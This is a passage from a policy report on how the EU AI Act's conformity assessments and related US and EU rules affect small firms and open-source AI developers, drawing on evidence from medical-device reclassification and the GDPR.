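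Entry increased when premarket checks were relaxed. It should have fallen if the checks had attracted more firms by reassuring buyers than they deterred through cost. This is evidence against the buyer-confidence argument for established products, which doctors already know well. It is much weaker evidence about new products, where Grennan and Town found that testing raised demand for stents.

### Whether patients were less safe

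Rogers concludes that safety did not systematically change when devices moved from Class III to Class II, but the figures are less reassuring. In the main comparison, hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from an average of 0.25, a statistically significant increase. Deaths rose by 0.9 a year, though this increase was significant only by a lenient standard. The other two comparisons gave similar results for hospitalisations, but these estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

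These are counts of reports, not rates. Many more devices came onto the market, so greater use may explain part of the rise. Rogers could link only three of the twelve device types to data on medical procedures, too few to work out the harm per use. The study found no consistent increase in harm after the move from Class III to Class II, but it can't show that the move was safe.

The results for devices moved from Class II to Class I are more encouraging. Hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than expected from the comparison devices. The actual number can't have dropped by much, because the average was only 0.14 a year to begin with. Reports of harm rose steeply among the comparison devices, and the reclassified ones avoided most of that rise. For the 15 device types with suitable data, the pattern held when Rogers divided the reports by the number of procedures.

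Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave makers of many Class II devices a defence against injury claims, and they lost it when their device moved to Class I. A firm that could now lose in court had more reason to prevent injuries. Makers whose devices moved from Class III to Class II kept the defence, which may be why those devices didn't become safer.

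Two further results support this explanation. Large firms became more than 150% more likely to file a patent that mentioned safety, while small firms responded less and their harm reports fell less, as the judgment-proof argument predicts. Rogers also examined devices that the FDA moved to Class I in 2015, whose makers had already lost their legal protection. The devices' safety did not detectably change, so competition alone probably didn't cause the earlier improvement.

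The age of the technology also mattered. When a device is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and testing before sale reveals some of them. After decades of use, engineers know the common failures and standards cover them. Rogers compared the change in safety with the age of each device type and found that, on average, relaxing the rules stopped making harm more serious at about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II, and 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. These ages are rough, especially the first, which comes from a small number of device types.

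All the device types in the study already existed when the FDA relaxed the rules, and the FDA chose ones it considered relatively safe for their class. The results therefore can't show what would happen if a regulator stopped checking a new technology or the riskiest products in a class.

### Web vendors after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It limits how organisations collect, share and use personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

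Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018 and recorded which vendors each home page contacted. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5.

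Websites mostly dropped smaller vendors. Across the industry, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Both figures are low because the calculation treats many different services as one market and each site uses several vendors. In advertising alone, the index rose from 348 to 436. Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

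Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration. Without them, it would have fallen by 6.2%. Both companies lost customers, but their smaller rivals lost proportionally more. The share of sites using Facebook fell from 50% to 45%.

The effect faded within months. By December, concentration across the industry was within 1% of its starting level, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Websites may have learned to comply without dropping vendors, or noticed that nobody was punishing noncompliance. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020.

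Johnson and colleagues also had no unaffected websites for comparison, because even foreign sites often changed how they treated European visitors. Websites' use of vendors had grown by about 6% in the year before the GDPR. The sudden drop in late May is hard to explain without it, but other changes in the industry could have affected the December figures.

Some economists had predicted that asking users for consent would favour large platforms, because people agree more readily to share data with a company they know. Such an advantage would be unrelated to compliance costs, but Johnson and colleagues found little sign of it. The concentration index rose by 25 points both among sites that used a consent or cookie-notice tool and among those that didn't, so the increase came mainly from the websites' choice of suppliers. That makes the finding more relevant to AI, where Hacker and colleagues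 heard of clients making a similar choice.

### Apps that disappeared or never appeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

Most of the apps that left had few users, so their loss probably mattered little to the public. The new apps that were never released may have mattered more. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, so the missing apps probably included many that people would have used. This suggests that developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a higher cost doesn't discourage only the weak ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the long-run loss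 to users is 32% of the value they got from apps, not counting the benefit of better privacy.

In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business altogether, so it probably understates the effect. Even so, these shares are so much smaller than the changes in the store that something besides the GDPR may have contributed to those changes.

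CNIL, the French data protection regulator, objects in *GDPR* (2025) that the app study measured Google Play's own actions. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change at Google alone can't explain the fall in entry. The objection is stronger for the exits, which Janßen and colleagues measured only at Google. Entry also began to fall before the GDPR applied. Developers may have been preparing for it, but another cause could have produced the same decline.

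The study counts apps, not firms. If a developer with ten apps withdrew seven neglected ones, its number of apps would fall by 70%, but the number of firms wouldn't change.

### Profits and the cost of data

Evidence on profits suggests a smaller burden. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used data on about 277,000 firms outside the EU to compare those in industries that sold a lot to European consumers with those in industries that sold less. Profits at the more exposed technology firms fell by 2.1%, while sales didn't change, which suggests that compliance costs, rather than lost customers, caused the drop. Across all the industries studied, they found no significant effect on profits.

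The effect on technology firms was no longer statistically significant from 2019. Most of the extra spending appeared in the accounts as unusual expenses, such as new computer systems. An established firm pays such a cost once, but each newcomer must still pay it before competing. The study can't show how many newcomers the cost deterred, because firms enter and leave the database for reasons unrelated to opening or closing.

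Whether small firms suffered more depends on the definition of size.

| Measure of size | Estimated effect on profits |
|---|---|
| Sales | No difference between small and large firms |
| Number of employees | Fall about two percentage points larger for small firms |
| Total assets | Significant fall for small firms, none for large ones |

Frey and Presidente conclude that smaller firms bore the main burden, but urge caution because their data contain too few small firms. They also counted any firm below its national average as small, and a few very large firms can raise that average.

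An earlier version of the study, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), reported much larger effects, with profits falling by 8% across all exposed firms and by almost twice as much among small technology companies. The 2024 version excluded European firms from its main estimates, covered fewer industries and measured exposure only through sales to consumers. The larger figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting the AI Act's effects.

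*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that firms responded to the GDPR as if data had become 20% more expensive. Overall production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.5%, which implies that data made up roughly 0.5% to 2.5% of them. If data made up 30% of an AI developer's costs, the same increase would raise its total costs by 6%. A small average increase across firms can therefore include much larger increases for those that depend heavily on data.

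### Studies that found little harm or some benefit

Johnson's *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023) finds that research on the GDPR "largely—though not universally" documents harm to firms. Some of the exceptions directly measured business results. Frey and Presidente cite a study by Aridor and colleagues that found no significant effect on an online travel company's revenue, and one by Zhuo and colleagues that found no significant fall in online activity. According to CNIL, Lefrere and colleagues found no harm to European content websites relative to American ones, and another study found that American financial firms ran better after complying.

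The law also created demand for new services. The average number of privacy-compliance vendors per website more than doubled by the end of 2018, from a tiny base, and Johnson and colleagues identified new vendors in that category. AI rules may similarly create work for small firms that test models or write documentation, while adding to the costs of other small businesses.

These findings are a reason not to treat web advertising and apps as typical, though none of them shows that the GDPR brought more firms into the markets it regulates. CNIL's main objection is that results from advertising technology overstate the cost for the rest of the economy, because advertising depends so heavily on personal data. CNIL enforces the GDPR in France and so has an interest in defending it, but the profit figures support its point.

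A country can have both high compliance costs and weak enforcement, since careful firms can spend heavily while their rivals ignore the law. CNIL is therefore wrong to argue that complaints about the two are at odds because "both cannot be true at the same time." Weak enforcement means that the studies measured the GDPR as firms experienced it in its first years, not as it would work if every firm complied.

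### What carries over to AI

The device and privacy rules each resemble the AI Act in some ways and differ from it in others.

| | US device classes | GDPR | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the main duty applies | Before sale | Whenever a firm handles personal data | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards |
| Who checks in advance | The FDA, for Class II and III | Usually nobody outside the firm | The provider or a notified body |
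| What the studies measured | The effect of lighter rules | The effect of stricter rules | No results yet |
| Products already on sale | Stayed on sale | Had to comply or leave | May stay until their design changes significantly |

The device study is the better guide to whether checks before sale keep firms out, and it shows that they do, at least when the checks are expensive. But the size of the effect doesn't apply to AI, where the savings are much smaller. Moving from Class III to Class II saved a device maker about $50 million on average. Renda and colleagues estimate that avoiding a notified body would save a 12-person AI firm between €47,000 and €68,000 in the first year. That can still matter to a firm with a turnover of €1.5 million, but it gives no reason to expect seven times as many newcomers.

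Self-declaration under the AI Act falls somewhere between Class II and Class I, since it involves no outside review but keeps the detailed requirements. Moving a product from a notified body to self-declaration would therefore probably attract more new firms, though fewer than also removing the requirements would.

The safety improvement in Class I is unlikely to carry over to many AI systems. It seems to have depended on injured patients suing companies that could pay, and rejected job applicants are much less likely to sue. The Class I products were also old, while hiring tools built on large language models have existed for only a few years and their makers are still discovering how they fail. Evidence that regulators can safely relax checks on hospital beds therefore doesn't justify relaxing them for these tools.

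The GDPR is a weaker guide to the effect of a check before sale. It applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, while the AI Act's assessments cover only high-risk systems. It also reduced income, not just raised costs. In the German survey, 38% of developers who earned money from advertising said their revenue had fallen. Assessing a CV-screening tool raises its maker's costs but doesn't remove the maker's usual source of income.

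A sudden exit like the one from Google Play is unlikely under the AI Act because systems already on sale have a grace period. The total number of firms could therefore look stable for several years even as fewer new firms enter the market.

The finding about web vendors may apply more directly to AI, because it concerns how business customers behave when a new law makes them nervous. If the GDPR is a guide, part of AI buyers' shift towards large providers will fade as they learn what the law requires, though a start-up with little cash may fail before then.

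Biometric systems could provide a direct test. If the remaining harmonised standards arrive only after December 2027, biometric providers will then gain the option of self-declaration, which most other Annex III providers will have used all along. The standards would help both groups, so researchers could count first-time providers in the EU database before and after the standards appear and compare the change in biometrics with the change elsewhere, much as Rogers did with devices. They would have to leave out biometric systems for the police, which follow a different route.

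## How the rules reach open developers and small model makers

The studies of device and privacy rules counted firms, patents and apps. Many open developers, such as volunteers and university groups, aren't firms and sell nothing. Others are companies that give a model away to attract customers for something else. The AI Act exempts much of their work, but not high-risk systems, which are the ones that need a conformity assessment.

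### Why product law fits open release badly

Product law works best when one maker decides what a product is for, sells it and can recall it. The AI Act's requirements for a system depend partly on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A developer who uploads a language model may describe no particular use. People who download it can use it to write poetry or rank job applicants without the developer knowing.

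It can also be hard to say who the maker is. One group trains a base model, another fine-tunes it, someone else compresses it to run on a laptop, and a company builds it into an app. The Act's definition of a provider includes individuals and any "other body", whether or not they charge for the product, so an informal group can be a provider.

A company that hosts its own model can switch it off within minutes. The developer of a downloadable model can delete the original file and post a warning, but copies people have already downloaded keep working. Nor can the developer collect the performance data that providers of high-risk systems are supposed to gather under the Act after release.

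A free model also brings in no money to pay for the paperwork. Renda and colleagues' figures imply that a 12-person firm without a quality management system would spend at least €132,000 in the first year, even if it assessed its own product. A project that receives €10,000 a year in donations would need more than 13 years to raise that much.

### What the open-source exemption covers

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text. The exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, banned practices, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots and image generators. A volunteer who offers employers an open CV-screening tool can't avoid conformity assessment by choosing an open licence.

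The 2026 amendments made the exception for banned practices more important by prohibiting systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. A general image model can fall under the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. When users get around the safeguards, the corrective measures the European Union expects depend on how the provider distributed the system. An open developer could publish a safer version, for example, but couldn't be expected to repair every copy.

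*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a product built on another company's general-purpose model is regulated separately from the model, and each has its own provider and duties.

A provider of a general-purpose model must normally write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open licence removes the first two duties if the developer also publishes the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open if it forbids commercial use or requires very large companies to ask permission.

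| Released under an open licence | Duties the licence removes | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk AI system | Almost all | Transparency, for chatbots and generated content |
| High-risk AI system | None | Conformity assessment and all other provider duties |
| General-purpose model | Technical documentation and information for firms that build on it | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
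| General-purpose model with systemic risk | None | All model duties, including risk evaluation and incident reports |

None of the model duties involves a CE mark or a notified body.

### How much computing power makes a difference

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers usually estimate the number of calculations as

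C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ calculations. A 400-billion-parameter model trained on the same text takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training calculations as a rough sign that a model which generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching 10²³ would cost about $140,000, which a university group might afford. Reaching 10²⁵, the threshold for presuming systemic risk, would cost about $14 million. Few volunteer projects will reach that threshold, although cheaper chips will gradually bring in smaller developers.

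Someone who fine-tunes an existing model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change is large. Under the guidelines, a change should count as large only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or 1/50,000 of that threshold. A new provider that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes.

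This spares nearly all small developers who adapt open models, but computing power is a crude measure of risk. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, a safeguard the original developer may have spent months on. Under the guidelines, the person who removes it would normally have no model duties.

### What a supplier must share

Computing power does not affect who must assess a high-risk system. Under Article 25, a person or company takes over the provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turns an open chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on these duties because it has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one.

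The new provider then needs information from the original one. The 2024 text required the original provider to cooperate and supply what was necessary, but gave little detail about what that included. The amended article lists technical documentation good enough for assessing compliance, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing and validation. This should help small firms that build on a large company's system, since they have little power to negotiate for the same information.

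The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A volunteer project can do this with one sentence in its release notes, but a large company can do the same and leave a small customer to test the system without help.

Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a system, model, tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amendments added models to this list. Developers who publish tools or components under an open licence are exempt, unless they are publishing a general-purpose model.

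That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the lighter duties for open models. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model doesn't have to prepare information for firms that build on it, yet Article 25 appears to require a written agreement with every high-risk provider that uses it. If 300 firms used the model in high-risk products, the developer would need agreements with 300 firms it has never heard of. A standard agreement attached to the licence might be enough, but the article doesn't say so. The AI Office may publish free template contract terms, which would help most if they covered this case.

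Open developers of narrow models have an easier position. A model that only detects a document's language isn't general-purpose, so its developer can rely on the exemption for components.

### Open-source stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's software security law, has a category that the AI Act lacks, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open software meant for commercial use. A typical steward is a foundation that maintains a widely used encryption library.

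A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report serious security problems to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. It doesn't carry out a conformity assessment or affix the CE mark, and authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules. A company that builds the library into a product it sells must assess the product and check that the library doesn't weaken it. Individual contributors have no duties for software they aren't responsible for. Most of the law applies from 11 December 2027.

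The Cyber Resilience Act also makes assessment easier for open products that a firm does place on the market. Some important types of software, such as password managers, need a notified body if the maker hasn't fully applied suitable standards, but makers of open-source versions can assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation. Outsiders can then check it, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of self-declaration. The AI Act has no such option, so an open biometric system currently needs a notified body like any other.

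An organisation that maintains an open AI model has either the full duties of a provider for its type of product or almost none. Stewardship is a middle position that suits a foundation with a few employees. But it would help less with AI than with ordinary software, because a steward can often fix a security flaw with a few lines of code, while correcting biased output may require new data and another round of training.

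### State laws with revenue thresholds

California and New York regulate the most powerful models by computing power and revenue instead of use. California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

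New York's RAISE Act originally used a test based partly on what a company spent on computing. The legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's thresholds, and the amended act applies from 1 January 2027.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ calculations | More than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Revenue for the heavier duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
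| Main heavier duty | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

At the prices assumed above, 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $140 million, before staff and failed experiments. The computing threshold therefore excludes the twelve-person firm, university groups and volunteers, but covers the largest American developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A start-up with $200 million in funding and no revenue could also cross it. In California, that start-up would have to publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, but would not have to publish a full risk plan.

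Neither law has a general exemption for open models. A company that publishes the weights of a large enough model has the same duties as one that sells access. In California, someone who fine-tunes such a model is covered only if their own work uses more than 10²⁶ calculations.

Neither law requires an outside assessor to approve a model, so compliance costs less than a notified-body assessment but involves less checking. The laws also don't cover most of the harms that the AI Act's high-risk rules target, because a system such as a hiring tool that discriminates against women needs very little computing power. The thresholds avoid some of the problems with relief based on staff numbers, since a five-person company with $600 million in revenue would not count as small.

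Some large developers have backed similar thresholds, which counts against the idea that they want rules to hurt smaller rivals. In 2025, Anthropic proposed exempting start-ups and very small companies, as measured by revenue or research spending. OpenAI has proposed writing SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois bill into federal law and overriding state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. One national law would save small developers from following several state laws, but its effect on them would depend on whether Congress kept the thresholds.

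### Review before release in the United States

The federal government's approach is less predictable. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release.

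By its own terms, the order creates no mandatory licensing. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality. They returned on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these actions together amount to licensing, because other companies have seen what may happen if they refuse a request.

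Officials showed the finished framework to a few companies in August but did not publish it. AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that month that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. In September, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

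Firms with government contacts have an advantage in such a system because they know what reviewers want and can ask questions before finishing a model. Semafor reports industry concerns that firms that weren't briefed may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Stan (2026) makes the same complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. By contrast, a ten-person biometric firm in Europe can read the AI Act's requirements, and a notified body that refuses a certificate must give reasons.

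Yet Anthropic's contacts didn't stop it from losing two products for almost three weeks. Being out of favour endangers a company as much as being small does. Lawfare wrote during the dispute that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If so, the government's discretion helped Anthropic's large competitors more than any small firm.

Most small developers will never submit a model, because theirs aren't advanced enough. They therefore avoid the delay and the limits that the framework puts on employees' access during review, but they could still lose customers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports fears that buyers will choose closed models with apparent government approval over open ones that nobody has reviewed. If review gives buyers more confidence in a model, it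 puts developers who can't get their models reviewed at a disadvantage. No sales figures yet show whether buyers behave this way.

Publishing the framework would let people check for favouritism by comparing how long reviews took and how they ended. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

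### The dispute over open weights

The framework says it doesn't restrict open models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering whether to include open-weight models in the reviews. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

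Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can test a model without asking its developer's permission. A researcher can look for hidden biases, publish the results and let others repeat the work on the same version. Open weights also help small firms compete. The twelve-person firm could build its hiring tool without paying a large developer for every use, and no supplier could raise its prices or withdraw the model. A firm running a downloaded model would have kept working in June, when Anthropic's customers lost both models overnight.

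The same permanence worries critics, because a developer can't take back an open model that turns out to help people build weapons or break into computers, and users can often remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should reduce serious risks whether or not they release the weights, and that government reviews should therefore include open models. The article concedes that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed models.

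Suppose a fault in a model causes €10,000 of harm a day and the developer discovers it after 30 days. If the developer hosts the model and fixes it at once, the total harm is €300,000. If users run their own copies and 40% of the daily harm continues after the fix because some never update, the total after a year is €1.64 million. Outside researchers might find the fault in an open model sooner, say after ten days, but the total would still be €1.52 million.

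Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a hosted one with the same fault. But most small open models could do only limited harm, and stronger models are already available to download, so withholding one more would prevent little. The case for a check before release is strongest for a model that adds a dangerous ability no downloadable model had before, and few volunteers can afford to train such a model from scratch.

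### A volunteer group's model in a hospital

Suppose six volunteers fine-tune an open 8-billion-parameter language model on public medical texts and upload it under an open licence. A European hospital wants to use it to read nurses' notes and suggest which emergency patients doctors should see first. Annex III lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Software that guides treatment decisions is usually also a medical device that a notified body must assess.

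The volunteers' fine-tuning is far too small to make them providers of a new general-purpose model. Responsibility for assessing the triage tool depends on who builds it and for whom.

| What happens | Provider of the tool | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds the tool on the model and sells it | The company | A notified body checks it under device law and the AI Act together |
| The volunteers build the tool and install it at the hospital | The volunteers | The same as for the company |
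| The volunteers publish only the model, and the hospital builds the tool for itself | The hospital | Usually the hospital itself, if it meets device law's conditions for in-house devices |

If a company sells the tool, the volunteers do not have to assess it, and the hospital is only a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers' representatives about it.

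If the volunteers install a complete tool, they can't rely on the open-source exemption, because the tool is high-risk. The Act also covers supplying a system directly to its first user, and its definition of that doesn't mention commerce. This weakens the argument that the volunteers fall outside the Act because it covers market supply only "in the course of a commercial activity". At the median fees reported by device makers, the two certificates alone would cost €82,500. The volunteers would almost certainly give up or publish the model for research only.

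If the developers publish only the model, the hospital that turns it into a triage tool is responsible for the conformity assessment. European device law lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without a notified body if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets their needs. The AI Act still lists triage as high-risk. The amended Act sends systems that fall under both laws to the procedure in device law, but device law has no procedure for in-house devices. The cautious course is for the hospital to follow the AI Act's self-declaration route and check the tool against Articles 8 to 15.

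The hospital never saw the base model's training data, so the technical documentation will have gaps. The base model's developer must publish a summary of that data, but not the data itself. Article 25 also seems to require a written agreement between the hospital and the volunteers, because the volunteers' model can probably still do many kinds of task. If the volunteers had trained it to produce only an urgency score, it would more likely count as a component, and they could ignore this rule.

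Open weights make the testing easier because the hospital can run the model on its own computers, without sending patient records to another company. Suppose the hospital tests the tool on past visits, and it flags 184 of the 200 urgent cases, or 92%. Among the 30 urgent patients who needed an interpreter, it flags only 21, or 70%. The hospital could then retrain the model, or have a nurse review every patient who needs an interpreter.

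The hospital must also monitor the tool while it is in use. If the volunteers discover a dangerous fault a year later, they can publish a warning and a corrected version, but they don't know who has the old one. Someone at the hospital has to watch for the warning, stop using the tool if necessary, and test the new version before installing it.

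## Designs that could cut the burden and keep the protection

Much of what a small provider spends on assessment does not make its system safer. A hospital that tests a volunteer group's model may repeat another hospital's work, and a 12-person firm may pay a lawyer to interpret articles that thousands of other firms also have to interpret. Legislators and researchers have proposed several ways to remove such costs, some of which would be easier for a careless firm to exploit than others.

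### Relief based on company size

The European Union's 2026 amendments let SMEs and small mid-caps supply their technical documentation on a simplified form. Notified bodies must accept the form, but they can still reject what a firm writes in it or ask for more evidence.

Fewer firms can use the simpler quality management system. An SME can't use it if it has a partner or linked enterprise, which usually means that another company owns at least 25% of it, or that it owns at least 25% of another company. The size rules make exceptions for some investors, such as venture capital funds and universities. But if a large customer bought 30% of the 12-person firm, the firm would have to build the full quality system.

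| Relief | Independent SME | SME with a partner or linked enterprise | Small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified documentation form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified quality management system | Yes | No | No |
| Quality system in proportion to the firm's size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reduced notified-body fees | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The simpler quality system could save the most, because staff time costs far more than notified-body fees.

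So far these are mostly promises. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to write the guidelines on simpler quality systems during 2026. Neither the guidelines nor the documentation form seems to have appeared by early December. Firms must use the Commission's form to simplify their documentation, so they can't do so until the form exists. Guidance on monitoring a product after sale, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the deadline for Annex III systems.

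The effect on safety depends on what the guidelines let firms leave out. Skipping the tests that a retrained model must pass would reduce safety, but having one employee hold several roles in a small team is probably harmless. There is no experience with the 2024 version for microenterprises, because the high-risk duties have never applied. Consumer and labour groups object most to relief for mid-caps, while Raposo objects that the amendments left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

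### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Every member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned, and may share it with other countries. The firm and the authority agree a plan and work through legal questions together. The authority then writes an exit report. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes this report as a way to speed up access to the market.

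SMEs have priority access to regulatory sandboxes, and they pay nothing unless the authority has exceptional costs (European Commission, *Article 58*). A sandbox mainly spares them legal fees and wrong guesses about what the rules require. The 12-person firm in the earlier example paid €35,000 for legal opinions on Articles 9 to 15, and free answers from the authority could replace much of that advice. The firm would still have to do the whole assessment. Ahern points out that a sandbox can't relax the AI Act's requirements or give a presumption of conformity.

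Regulatory sandboxes will admit few firms. Spain's, the most advanced, opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). If all 27 member states ran a sandbox of that size, together they could take 324 systems at a time. The guidelines that Spain's authority has published based on the experience may help more firms than the sandbox itself. The AI Office may also open a sandbox and must give small firms priority there. But that sandbox would cover only systems the Office supervises, and few of those come from small firms.

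The best-known evidence comes from Britain, whose financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that entered the sandbox with firms that didn't. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

The regulator chose which firms to admit, so the entrants may have been better businesses that would have raised more money anyway. To address this, the researchers also compared firms admitted early with firms admitted later, since the regulator had chosen both groups, and the result held. That comparison can't rule out an effect of timing, because a firm may apply just as it prepares to look for investors. Investors may also have treated admission as a sign of quality and moved money away from equally good firms that weren't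 admitted. The study measured fundraising, not safety or the number of firms in the market.

The main danger to safety is that providers will choose the most lenient country, as both Ahern and Marcelin warn. Member states have since agreed on a recommendation that sets common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, which allow temporary exemptions from some legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation doesn't override the AI Act, so an AI firm shouldn't count on an exemption.

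The selection criteria could also disadvantage open developers. A draft of the Commission's detailed rules would let authorities consider whether a project is economically viable. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), noted that the AI Act contains no such criterion and asked for objective measures if the Commission keeps the criterion. A volunteer project with no revenue could easily fail this test.

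### Evidence that several firms can reuse

If 50 firms build on the same base model, one laboratory could test the model's resistance to hacking and all 50 could cite the result. If testing the base model costs b and testing each finished product costs s, sharing the base model test reduces the total cost for n firms from n × (b + s) to b + n × s.

The AI Act now contains one rule of this kind. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The amendments also allow fines for suppliers that withhold information they must share under Article 25, which should make large suppliers more willing to answer small customers.

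The saving for a small firm is modest. Renda and colleagues estimate that meeting the requirements costs €29,277 per system. If the supplier's evidence covered half the robustness and accuracy work and a quarter of the record-keeping, the firm would save about €6,500, or 22% of that cost. But this is only 3% of the 12-person firm's high first-year estimate of €217,000, because most of that estimate is for the quality management system.

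Reuse also removes repeated checks, which sometimes catch mistakes. If a test has a 5% chance of missing a serious fault in the base model and all 50 firms rely on it, there is a 5% chance that the fault reaches every one of their products. A second test by an independent laboratory would reduce that chance to 0.25%, and would add only one test instead of 49. Publishing the evidence would also help, since any of the 50 firms could then notice an error.

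The evidence would be easier to reuse if it followed a common standard, but work on one has barely begun. EPRS reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission points developers to a code of practice, but following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. Developers of base models may also object to publishing evidence that helps their competitors, and a developer that gives its model away has no obvious way to recover the cost of producing the evidence.

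### Public tests, free standards and shared tools

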